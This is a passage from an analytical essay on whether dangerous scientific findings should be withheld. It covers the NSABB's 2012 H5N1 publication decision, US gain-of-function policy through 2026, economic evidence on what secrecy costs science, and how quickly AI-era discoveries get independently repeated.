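NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supported unrestricted communication unless the information could be "directly misused to pose a significant and near-term risk", or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. In March, the majority of the board concluded that the revised papers passed this test.

Most of the board had come to think the papers were less dangerous. In the autumn, the board had feared that the findings would let others make an H5N1 strain that spread through the air between mammals. In March, the majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both airborne and highly *pathogenic*, meaning likely to cause severe disease. Fouchier said his revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB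 H5N1 reversal*. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and another influenza virus, had not killed any either. The experiments had not changed, so the board had at first either misunderstood them or had too little information to judge them.

The majority also saw more benefit in publishing. NIH (2012) said the board had considered unpublished epidemiological data, advice from influenza experts and security information. The board believed knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and help officials decide whether to maintain vaccine stockpiles. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said his team had been able to explain how few changes a key protein in the circulating viruses would need. Some of the new evidence, including a classified security briefing, was confidential, so outsiders could not check how much it supported the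 decision.

Another reason was international cooperation. Scientists tracking H5N1 depended on samples from the countries where it circulated. Indonesia had stopped sharing its samples in 2007 because it feared it could not afford vaccines made from them. The board worried that redaction would make other countries think the United States was withholding useful health information from them.

The promised system for secure access to the withheld details also did not exist. The board's majority and minority both called for one, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Details withheld from publication could lose the export-control exemption for public research, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might require a licence. Copies held by US agencies might be open to freedom-of-information requests. The people with a legitimate need for the details worked in laboratories and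 health ministries in many countries, so keeping the details from spreading further would have been hard.

The board did not list the lack of a secure system for sharing the details as a reason to publish, but the December plan could not work without one. The plan was supposed to keep most of the public-health benefit by giving the details to selected people. Without secure access, redaction would have withheld them from surveillance laboratories as well as attackers. A year later, researchers published a description of a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence. This showed that redaction was possible in biology, but it did not solve the problem of sharing what was left out.

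Some virologists would have objected even to a working system of restricted access. The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem (quoted in Zimmer, 2011). Nobody would think to put such people on an access list in advance. His argument is good for basic research but applies less to surveillance, where officials know which laboratories test samples.

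### The six who voted no

The dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They read the same data as the majority and concluded that some of his viruses were airborne and apparently as pathogenic as the original H5N1 strain, which was known to be highly pathogenic in humans. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

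They also doubted that publication would help surveillance soon. Viruses in nature might not evolve the way Fouchier's had in the laboratory, and focusing on his mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible influenza virus before it spread. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, later complained to NIH that the meeting's agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication.

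Both sides of the vote agreed that Fouchier should not add anything that would help someone build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. They disagreed mainly about whether the paper already contained such information. Experiments on ferrets could not settle this, because a virus that does not kill ferrets may still kill people, and nobody could ethically test it in humans.

The board's test also had a weakness, because it covered near-term risk, while publication is permanent. A method that only a few specialists could use in 2012 may become usable by many more people as DNA synthesis gets cheaper and software improves. A custodian using a similar test should ask how much a finding would help an attacker in ten or twenty years, as well as today.

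### What publication gained and what it risked

The papers gave surveillance laboratories specific mutations to watch for. The blog emptywheel (2012) reported that *Science* devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and made it free to read. Another paper in that issue found that some natural viruses already had some of the necessary mutations, though the researchers could not calculate how likely the rest were to evolve. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists checked its genome for mutations associated with mammals. But many other studies contributed to the list of mutations they looked for, so it is hard to say how much these two papers helped.

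The cattle outbreak also supports the dissenters' point about slow surveillance. Genetic evidence suggests the virus circulated in cattle for months before anyone identified it, and a list of dangerous mutations cannot help until someone collects and sequences a sample.

The benefit to vaccines is harder to identify. Officials choose strains for influenza vaccines mainly by testing whether antibodies raised against each strain recognise circulating viruses. Knowing which mutations help a virus spread may help them decide which strain needs a vaccine first, but it doesn't show whether the vaccine will work. The board's majority had described these benefits as potential and said they needed more research. The evidence since then does not show that either paper led to a vaccine or stopped an outbreak.

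There is no publicly documented attack or outbreak caused by someone using the papers. On the day *Science* published Fouchier's paper, emptywheel declared that the board's fears had been "entirely unfounded". It was far too early to know, and even 14 years without a known case is weak evidence. Suppose the papers led to a detectable act of misuse with the same probability *p* each year. The chance of seeing none in 14 years is

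(1 − *p*)^14.

The chance of seeing nothing over this period is still 5% when *p* is about 0.19, so the record rules out only quite a high risk. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 98.6%, yet a risk of that size could be unacceptable if a single success might start a pandemic. The real risk has probably also changed as laboratory tools improved. A secret state programme could also use the papers without outsiders finding out.

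The record counts against the most alarming prediction, that publication would quickly enable an attack, but it provides much less evidence about the dissenters' broader concern that the information was too dangerous to distribute.

### Rules for the next experiment

The NSABB argued in March 2012 that reviewers should identify dual-use problems early in a project rather than when a paper is ready for publication. The government issued a policy based on that principle the same week. Most of the rules that followed concerned which experiments the government would fund.

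| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Agencies had to review projects they funded on 15 listed agents and toxins |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Universities and other funded institutions had to identify and manage such research themselves |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
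| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens | Allowed funding again after a higher-level review |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Brought the two systems together, with effect from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Banned that funding and replaced the earlier policies |

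*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Much of it is harmless, so each policy has had to define which research is dangerous. The 2014 pause followed accidents at US government laboratories that summer, when people became concerned about leaks as well as deliberate misuse. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the combined policy was due to take effect.

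The policy the United States Government (2026) adopted on 20 July replaces lists of pathogens with a broader definition. It bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if it is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and a change in which species an agent infects. The definition of serious harm explicitly includes an information hazard, so the knowledge an experiment would produce can be a reason not to fund it, even if the organism never leaves the laboratory.

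Borderline projects need a recommendation from a single independent review board, which should normally answer within 90 days. Scientists must immediately stop any work that may meet the definition of dangerous research and notify their funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

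Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and he welcomes this. Microbiologists have been less enthusiastic. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. This partly continues the 2012 argument between the board's majority and minority about how much such experiments help public health.

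The ban was not fully in operation by the end of November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects NIH had already flagged would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage, which ran out on 17 November, and 180 days in another, which would extend the deadline to January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed no NIH guidance for the policy in late November.

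These rules mostly don't cover scientists who work entirely without federal money. The policy encourages their institutions to adopt similar reviews and warns that refusing may affect future funding, but it says that stopping all such research would require new legislation. A working group will consider how to cover private work.

The policy also leaves journals considerable freedom. It suggests that they consider special review procedures for risky manuscripts, and it requires authors to explain their precautions if a journal asks. It directs institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. But it does not create a secure way to share sensitive results, which both sides of the NSABB wanted in 2012.

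### When the work takes hours

By the time the NSABB reviewed the H5N1 papers, the modified viruses were already in laboratories and could escape by accident. News of the result had spread, and the researchers had planned their work expecting to publish it. If the work had been reviewed before the experiments began, reviewers could have considered whether to do them at all and agreed on who would receive the details.

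An AI can produce a hazardous result much faster than the new policy's reviewers can respond. The new US review board may take 90 days, and MegaSyn could have repeated its six-hour run 360 times in that period. A review before the work starts may also miss a hazardous result from a question that seemed harmless.

US policy mostly does not require a review at this stage. It does not ban purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Its restrictions on dangerous research apply when someone tries to create or modify the agent in the laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with banning funding for research that uses AI.

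There is a reasonable case for this approach, because a computer design can be wrong and cannot infect anyone. Researchers still have to make the organism, which gives reviewers another chance to intervene. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* describes AI-designed viruses that researchers have already built, though these infect bacteria. But the second review only stops people who submit to it, so an attacker can skip it if a custodian publishes a dangerous design.

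Reviewing an oracle's finding after it exists can still be in time, as long as nobody has acted on it or passed it on. A custodian can send sensitive answers to reviewers before the user sees them, whereas the NSABB had to review a result that magazines had already reported. The custodian still has to choose the reviewers and arrange a lawful way to share details before the oracle starts work. In 2012, the US government failed to arrange secure access to the two H5N1 papers in the three months it had.

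## What does secrecy cost science?

Redacting the H5N1 papers could have hampered disease surveillance as well as attackers. A custodian deciding whether to withhold a finding needs to know how large such side effects are likely to be. Other scientists may never do the research the finding would have prompted. Mistakes may survive because few people can check the work, and defenders may be slower to prepare. The people who know the secret also gain an advantage over everyone else. Economists have measured the lost research fairly well, but there is much less evidence about the other three side effects.

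### Research that nobody does

The closest historical parallel is a wartime forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act. Between 1940 and 1945, the US patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly 1 in 25 applications. At the height of the war, the orders covered more than half the applications in the most affected fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

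Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass release to estimate how secrecy affected later invention. He compared inventions that stayed secret for years with those that stayed secret for months, because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison with open patents would have reflected that choice. He measured each secret patent against open patents of the same class and filing year, then looked at how the gap changed between 1940 and 1945.

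Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. The 1940 patents mainly lost citations from patents filed three or four years after them, and later inventors cited both groups about equally. Gross calls this a missing generation of inventions. He found no such effect on citations by the firm that owned the patent, which already knew about the invention. He also found no detectable loss for government contractors, perhaps because they could ask to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

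The secrecy seems to have kept the patented ideas out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in books or other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. This evidence can't show whether foreign spies had the ideas.

A milder restriction also reduced research. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome but used contracts to limit its use. Academics could use the data freely for non-commercial work, while companies had to negotiate a licence for any product. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public Human Genome Project sequenced it too, and by 2003 it had sequenced every Celera gene.

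Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. This gap arose partly because the public project had targeted the most promising genes first. Williams therefore followed the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. She estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

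The First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. Journals arrived late or not at all, and Allied scientists kept boycotting colleagues from Germany and its allies after the fighting ended. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to older enemy research did not fall in the same way, so most scientists probably failed to cite the new work because they hadn't seen it, not because they refused to.

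They then followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing fields that had relied on leading research from the other side with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had not. The estimates imply that the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year than if they had fared like the biologists. Scientists in the most dependent fields also became much less likely to write a paper that led to a Nobel nomination.

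Cheaper access had the opposite effect. In 1942, the US government took over German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books under six-month licences, according to the Cato Institute. Prices of German-owned books fell by 25% on average, the American Economic Association reports. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) compared citations to German-owned chemistry and mathematics books with citations to Swiss books in the same fields. Each 10% fall in price went with a 43% rise in citations. Citations rose most in places whose libraries acquired the books, including libraries at less wealthy institutions.

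### How much of this applies to a few findings?

None of these studies examined a custodian that publishes most of its results and withholds a handful.

| Study | What changed | Main difference from withholding a few findings |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | The government kept individual inventions secret | Secrecy covered large parts of some fields, during a war |
| Williams | A company restricted the use of individual genes | Scientists could see the data, and academics could use it |
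| Iaria and colleagues | Scientists lost contact with whole countries | The break affected nearly all new research from the other side |
| Biasi and Moser | Books became cheaper | Anyone who could afford the books could already read them |

Gross and Williams provide the best guide because both tracked what happened to individual results. Williams's estimate may be too low for a fully secret finding, since Celera let academics work on its genes. The wartime break in scientific exchange was too broad for its 33% loss to apply to a custodian withholding ten findings out of thousands. The evidence on book prices mainly shows that a modest obstacle can discourage researchers, especially at poorer institutions.

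The studies may also overstate the harm. Williams points out that scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, so total research may have fallen by less than the 20 to 30% drop in work on each Celera gene. The studies also count all follow-on research as a benefit. If a custodian withholds a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, some of the lost research is work the custodian wanted to prevent.

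### The toxin that had an antitoxin

Botulinum toxins cause botulism, a form of paralysis that can kill. Doctors treat it with antitoxins, antibodies that neutralise the toxin. There were seven known types of toxin, A to G, each needing a matching antitoxin.

In 2013 researchers reported a new botulinum toxin, which they called type H, from bacteria that had infected a baby. According to the review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, neither a mixture of the standard antitoxins nor a US Army antitoxin against all seven known types could neutralise it in mice. Because no antitoxin seemed to work, the researchers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence when they published their description.

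Later tests contradicted the claim that had justified the secrecy. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports that a combination of existing research antitoxins against types A and B did neutralise the bacteria's toxins. The combination needed the type B antitoxin because the bacteria also made an ordinary type B toxin. The new toxin turned out to be a hybrid of types A and F, and scientists renamed it FA.

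The original alarm had some basis. According to the review, existing antitoxins neutralised the hybrid at least 20 times less efficiently than standard toxins. A hospital might therefore have needed a larger dose, but that is very different from having no treatment.

The secrecy cannot have delayed this correction by much more than three years, because *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, February 2016) already used the new name. The delay was probably shorter, since testing would have taken some of that time anyway. Scientists also needed the toxin itself to test an antitoxin, and publishing the sequence would not have given them that.

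They could still have used the sequence to decide what to test. The part of the toxin that attaches to nerve cells closely resembles the same part of type A, which is a good reason to try type A antitoxin again. With more readers, someone might have noticed this sooner. The case doesn't prove that secrecy prolonged the mistake, but it shows that a custodian can withhold the evidence most useful for checking whether its reason for secrecy is sound.

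### Why AI findings make errors harder to catch

Readers are one of the main ways science finds its mistakes. Suppose each reader has an independent chance *q* of noticing an error. The chance that it survives *n* readers is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each reader has a 5% chance of catching an error (*q* = 5%), the error has about a 60% chance of surviving ten readers but only a 0.6% chance of surviving a hundred. This assumes that readers are independent, but people with the same training tend to miss the same things, which is a further problem for a custodian whose only readers are its own staff.

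An unpublished AI finding is especially vulnerable to this problem. It may be an untested prediction that is dangerous to test, and perhaps no person has worked through the reasoning behind it. Custodians will also tend to withhold the most alarming findings, which are more likely than average to overstate the danger. The predicted danger of the highest-scoring molecules on MegaSyn's list, for example, was probably too high.

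The custodian of a secret discovery could spend years guarding a false result. It might persuade a government to pay for defences against a weapon that wouldn't work, or use the result as a premise in later research. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the finding was true, mistaken or invented. For example, outside cryptographers could check Anthropic's lattice papers, but not the encryption discovery that remains secret.

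Publication does not guarantee that anyone will check a result, and a few good reviewers can catch more errors than a crowd. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting an error, the chance that all of them miss it is about 3%. A custodian can therefore reduce the risk of undetected errors without publishing, provided the reviewers see the full finding and have no stake in the result. There appears to be no study of how often withheld AI findings are wrong, so nobody knows how large this risk is in practice.

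### Slower defences

Economists have measured how secrecy affects products that depend on new knowledge, but not how it delays defences against an attack. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the other genes sequenced in 2001. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had already studied each gene, the gap shrank to 1.4 percentage points. The missing tests were few, but each could have helped patients get a diagnosis.

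Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference was gone by 1949. Other products may have served the same purposes in the meantime.

A vaccine or a detector goes through similar stages between discovery and use, so secrecy could delay it too. A mistaken finding that is kept secret can also mislead defenders. Pellett and colleagues note that early antitoxin is the only drug treatment that makes botulism milder and recovery faster. A health agency that believed no antitoxin worked against type H might have spent years developing a new one instead of checking how much of the existing one a patient needed.

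### Who benefits from knowing?

Drug companies' payments to Celera show how much early knowledge can be worth. They paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for its data, although they knew the public project would release the same genes within about two years. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

Secrecy can also protect established firms from competition. In Gross's study, small firms and those without government contracts were the most likely to stop patenting in fields where officials had made their inventions secret. Large firms were less affected, and Gross suggests that some may benefit, because secrecy keeps information from rivals who might have used it to build something better.

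An AI company that withholds a finding may gain by using it to guide its own research while competitors repeat the work, or by selling protection against a danger that only it understands. Such knowledge can also be valuable to investors, as Bitcoin's fall after the encryption warning shows. There is no evidence that anyone traded on advance knowledge of the warning, but a custodian would be wise to forbid its staff from trading on withheld findings.

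Some of the power that secrecy gives an AI company is political. Officials who cannot examine a finding have to rely on the company to tell them how dangerous it is, and the same company may want them to regulate its rivals or leave its own models alone. It can influence them without lying by choosing which findings to mention.

### Does a short delay cost much?

A defender of secrecy could accept all of this and still argue that withholding a few findings for a few months does little harm. The evidence partly supports this. Gross found smaller losses for inventions that spent less time in secret. The firms that stopped patenting were mainly those with the highest share of secret inventions, so a narrow policy is less likely to drive people out of a field. Between 2005 and 2015, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on only about 1 in 5,000 applications.

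A short delay may do lasting damage to research on a finding. Williams found that the number of papers published each year on genes released in 2003 eventually caught up with the number on genes released in 2002, but scientists still knew less about what the 2003 genes did. That gap was consistent with the permanent loss of one year of research, though the data might also fit a somewhat smaller loss.

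Even on that assumption, the total may be small. If a custodian withholds *N* findings for *d* years, and each would have led to *r* papers a year, the loss is roughly

*N* × *r* × *d*.

The genes in Williams's data were each the subject of about 0.24 papers a year on average. Withholding ten findings of that kind for a year would mean two or three fewer papers, which is a small loss in exchange for preventing even a modest risk of serious harm.

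Individual genes varied widely around the average, though. More than half led to no papers between 2001 and 2009, while one led to 231, or about 26 a year. Iaria and colleagues likewise found that losing access to the top 1% of research reduced scientists' output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. How much a short delay harms science therefore depends mainly on whether the custodian is withholding one of the few findings that many others would build on. MegaSyn's list of molecules was probably not such a finding, but a new way of attacking lattice-based cryptography might be.

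The reply also depends on a short delay staying short. During the war, any one of four agencies could have an invention declared secret, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted the order. Getting that agreement took two to six months, and an official at the time described a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" by leaving orders in place. One agency's records list 4,837 orders but only 311 individual releases. Two cryptography patent applications from the period stayed secret until 2000.

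The mass release of 1945 reversed this arrangement. Every secrecy order would end on a set date unless an agency asked for an exception within 90 days. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy. A custodian could adopt the same rule for findings whose danger should fade, such as software flaws awaiting repair, so that anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to justify it.

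## How long would a withheld finding stay unknown?

A short delay in publishing a finding helps only if the finding stays secret that long. It stops being secret when someone leaks it or someone else makes the same discovery, and whoever withholds it cannot control other people's research. Evidence on how often human scientists repeat each other's discoveries goes back a century, but most of the evidence about AI dates from 2026.

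### What lists of repeated discoveries show

Sociologists call a discovery that several people make independently a *multiple*. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiples are the normal case, and that most discoveries with a single discoverer would have been multiples if rivals hadn't dropped their projects after reading that someone else had finished. If he is right, a withheld finding will rarely stay unknown for long.

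These lists overstate the rate of rediscovery, mainly because people compiled them by looking for repeats. They leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they can't show what share of all discoveries are multiples. The entries can also be vague. Two inventors of "the steamboat" may have built quite different machines, whereas an attacker needs one particular molecule or algorithm. And many repeats came slowly. Merton and Elinor Barber collected 264 multiples. In about a fifth of them, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third, they were ten years or more apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other biologists rediscovered them in 1900.

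The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) that chance alone could produce lists like these. Suppose many people are searching and each has a small chance of making any given discovery. The probability that exactly *k* of them make it is then

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!,

where μ is the average number of times a possible discovery gets made. In this model, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is μ/3. Merton and Barber had 51 triples and 179 doubles, which gives a μ of about 0.85. Nobody would then make 43% of the possible discoveries, one person would make 36%, and several people would make 21%. So about 37% of the discoveries that anyone makes would be multiples, which is far from a rule.

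A custodian's odds are worse than that, because each multiple discovery has at least two discoverers. In the same model, a randomly chosen discoverer has a 57% chance that someone else also makes the discovery, though perhaps decades later. Merton's point about interrupted work also matters more for secret findings, because rivals who never see a paper have no reason to stop.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientific races in *Scooped!* and *Race to the Bottom* (both 2025), using a shared databank where biologists deposit the protein structures they work out. The databank usually keeps a structure hidden until publication, so if two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, neither can have copied it from the databank. Hill and Stein found that teams competed more over structures that looked more important in advance, and finished them faster.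 The most important findings may therefore stay secret for the shortest time, at least when rivals can see in advance that the question is important.

### Discoveries that people did keep secret

A few secret discoveries have known dates for both the original and the repeat.

| Discovery | Made in secret | Made again | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | American academics, 1974 to 1976 | 4 to 6 years |
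| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Over 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |
| The design of the hydrogen bomb | United States, 1951 | Soviet Union, 1954 | About 3 years |

James Ellis came up with the idea of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Clifford Cocks found a practical method there. GCHQ did not reveal their work until 1997. By then RSA had been public for twenty years, so the secrecy was mostly hiding that GCHQ had made the discovery first.

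A withheld finding can take years to rediscover, even when many researchers are studying the system it applies to. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by comparing how it scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. IBM discovered it while designing DES, the American encryption standard adopted in 1977. The company strengthened DES against the attack and agreed with the NSA to keep it secret. Academics didn't publish the technique until 1990, although they had studied DES closely for more than a decade and many suspected that its designers were hiding something.

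Rivals can take very different amounts of time to rediscover a withheld finding. The Soviet Union took about three years to reach the American hydrogen bomb design, while France took about sixteen. A finding stays secret only until the fastest rival reaches it. Neither rediscovery was fully independent, because the American test of 1952 had shown that such a bomb could work, and the Soviet Union also had spies.

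The table can't include secrets that nobody has rediscovered or declassified, so typical gaps may be longer than the ones it lists.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists learned in early 1939 that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. In February, Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements of these neutrons. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published evidence of them anyway in March, and an estimate of their number in April. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives.

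Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had broken out. Enrico Fermi had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. His result showed that sufficiently pure graphite would work in his planned reactor, which needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, and Fermi objected but agreed. American journals also began sending papers on fission to a committee before printing them.

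In Heidelberg in early 1941, Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got a figure that was too high, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which it could get only in small amounts from Norway. If Fermi had published his lower figure, Bothe would have had good reason to doubt his own.

Historians disagree about how much the error mattered. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) gives a less dramatic account, in which German scientists recognised the problem of impurities but army officials thought purer graphite would cost too much. The German effort was also far smaller than the American one and might well have failed even with good graphite. The secrecy may still have helped, because a rival repeated the experiment, got the wrong answer and had no published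 result to check it against. A list of multiple discoveries would not include such a case. The secrecy also had a drawback, because the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing.

### A simple model

Suppose *n* groups are each capable of making a withheld discovery, and each makes it at an average rate of *r* times a year. Leaks happen at a rate of *m* a year. In a very short time d*t*, the chance that the secret ends is (*nr* + *m*)d*t*. If the rates stay constant and the groups work independently, the chance that it survives for *t* years is

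e^(−(*nr* + *m*)*t*),

and the average time it lasts is

1 / (*nr* + *m*).

If 20 groups would each need ten years on average to make the discovery, together they would make it at a rate of two a year. Without leaks, the secret would last six months on average, with about a 14% chance of lasting a full year. These numbers, like the others in this model, are illustrations rather than estimates.

The model also implies that tight security matters most for findings that few others could make. If leaks happen once every two years on average (*m* = 0.5), a finding that 20 rival groups could make stays secret for an average of 4.8 months instead of six, so perfect security would gain little more than a month. With a single rival group, the same leaks cut the average from ten years to 20 months.

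AI may make the rate grow over time. Let the combined rate, *nr* + *m*, start at λ and double every *d* years. The median time before the secret ends is then

*d* × log₂(1 + (ln 2)² / (λ*d*)).

If a withheld finding has a constant rediscovery rate of 0.5 a year, the median time until someone rediscovers it is about 16.6 months. If that rate doubles every four months, the median falls to about 7.8 months. The effect is larger when the starting rate is low. At a constant 0.05 a year, the median is nearly 14 years, but with the same doubling it is less than 20 months. Nobody has measured how fast rediscovery rates are growing, and no rate can double forever. Still, a custodian who assumes that today's rate will continue could overestimate the median by more than a decade.

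### The same results, hours apart

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem in theoretical computer science. It concerns the *determinant* and the *permanent*, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. Computer scientists write this as VP ≠ VNP, where VP is roughly the class of formulas that are easy to calculate and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

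According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps for an *n* × *n* grid grows at least as fast as e^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), where *c* is a constant. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques looked similar, but RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the approaches differ in places. It also reports that Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI.

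Both companies also supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Three separately written checking programs had accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's caveat that no human mathematician had checked the proof. A computer also can't confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's description of it.

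The six hours separate the two releases. The discoveries may have been further apart, because a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does. OpenAI is less likely to have built its proof from Anthropic's paper, since six hours is very little time to write and formalise one. It needed 17 hours just to formalise and verify an earlier result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. So if Anthropic had kept its proof secret, it would probably have gained very little time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that both companies have also claimed faster algorithms for 3-SAT, another central problem in computer science.

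Two university teams came even closer in July, when both proved the same result about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop an eavesdropper from splitting a message into two readable copies. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that the teams submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart without knowing about each other. Researchers from both teams had heard the problem at the same talk earlier that month, and both teams gave it to the same OpenAI model. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that one of the researchers, Seyoon Ragavan, had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before. His co-discoverer Prabhanjan Ananth said that the first response to an open problem is now "to see if GPT solves it".

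Weaknesses in encryption can turn up in the same way. According to Anthropic, HAWK, the signature scheme that its model attacked in July, had been under expert review for two years before the model took 60 hours to improve on the best known attack. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that a separate team using an OpenAI model attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical route.

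These cases are also famous multiples, and the list has the same bias as the older ones. Some apparent multiples don't count. When an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, news of a rival human-written draft followed within hours, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But thezvi points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the rival draft is, by its author's account, far from ready.

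### Leak or rediscovery?

Leaks and rediscoveries are separate events in the model, but they can be hard to tell apart in practice. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had unpublished work on closely related questions. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI followed a direction it had learned from them, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI denies this. OpenAI says, in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that it had heard a rumour that the pair had a solution but never saw their work, and that the two proofs differ significantly.

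According to the same statement, OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. A custodian that discusses a secret finding with another company's chatbot might therefore make rediscovery more likely without anyone intending to leak it.

People can also learn that a secret exists before they learn what it is. A week before the NSA's public warning about encryption, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he was "virtually certain" AI labs were holding at least one major unpublished result in the field. He was much less sure what it was, and worried that the details had been garbled in retelling. A rumour like this leaves the finding secret but can raise *r*, because other groups get a better idea of where to search.

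### How many groups could repeat the work?

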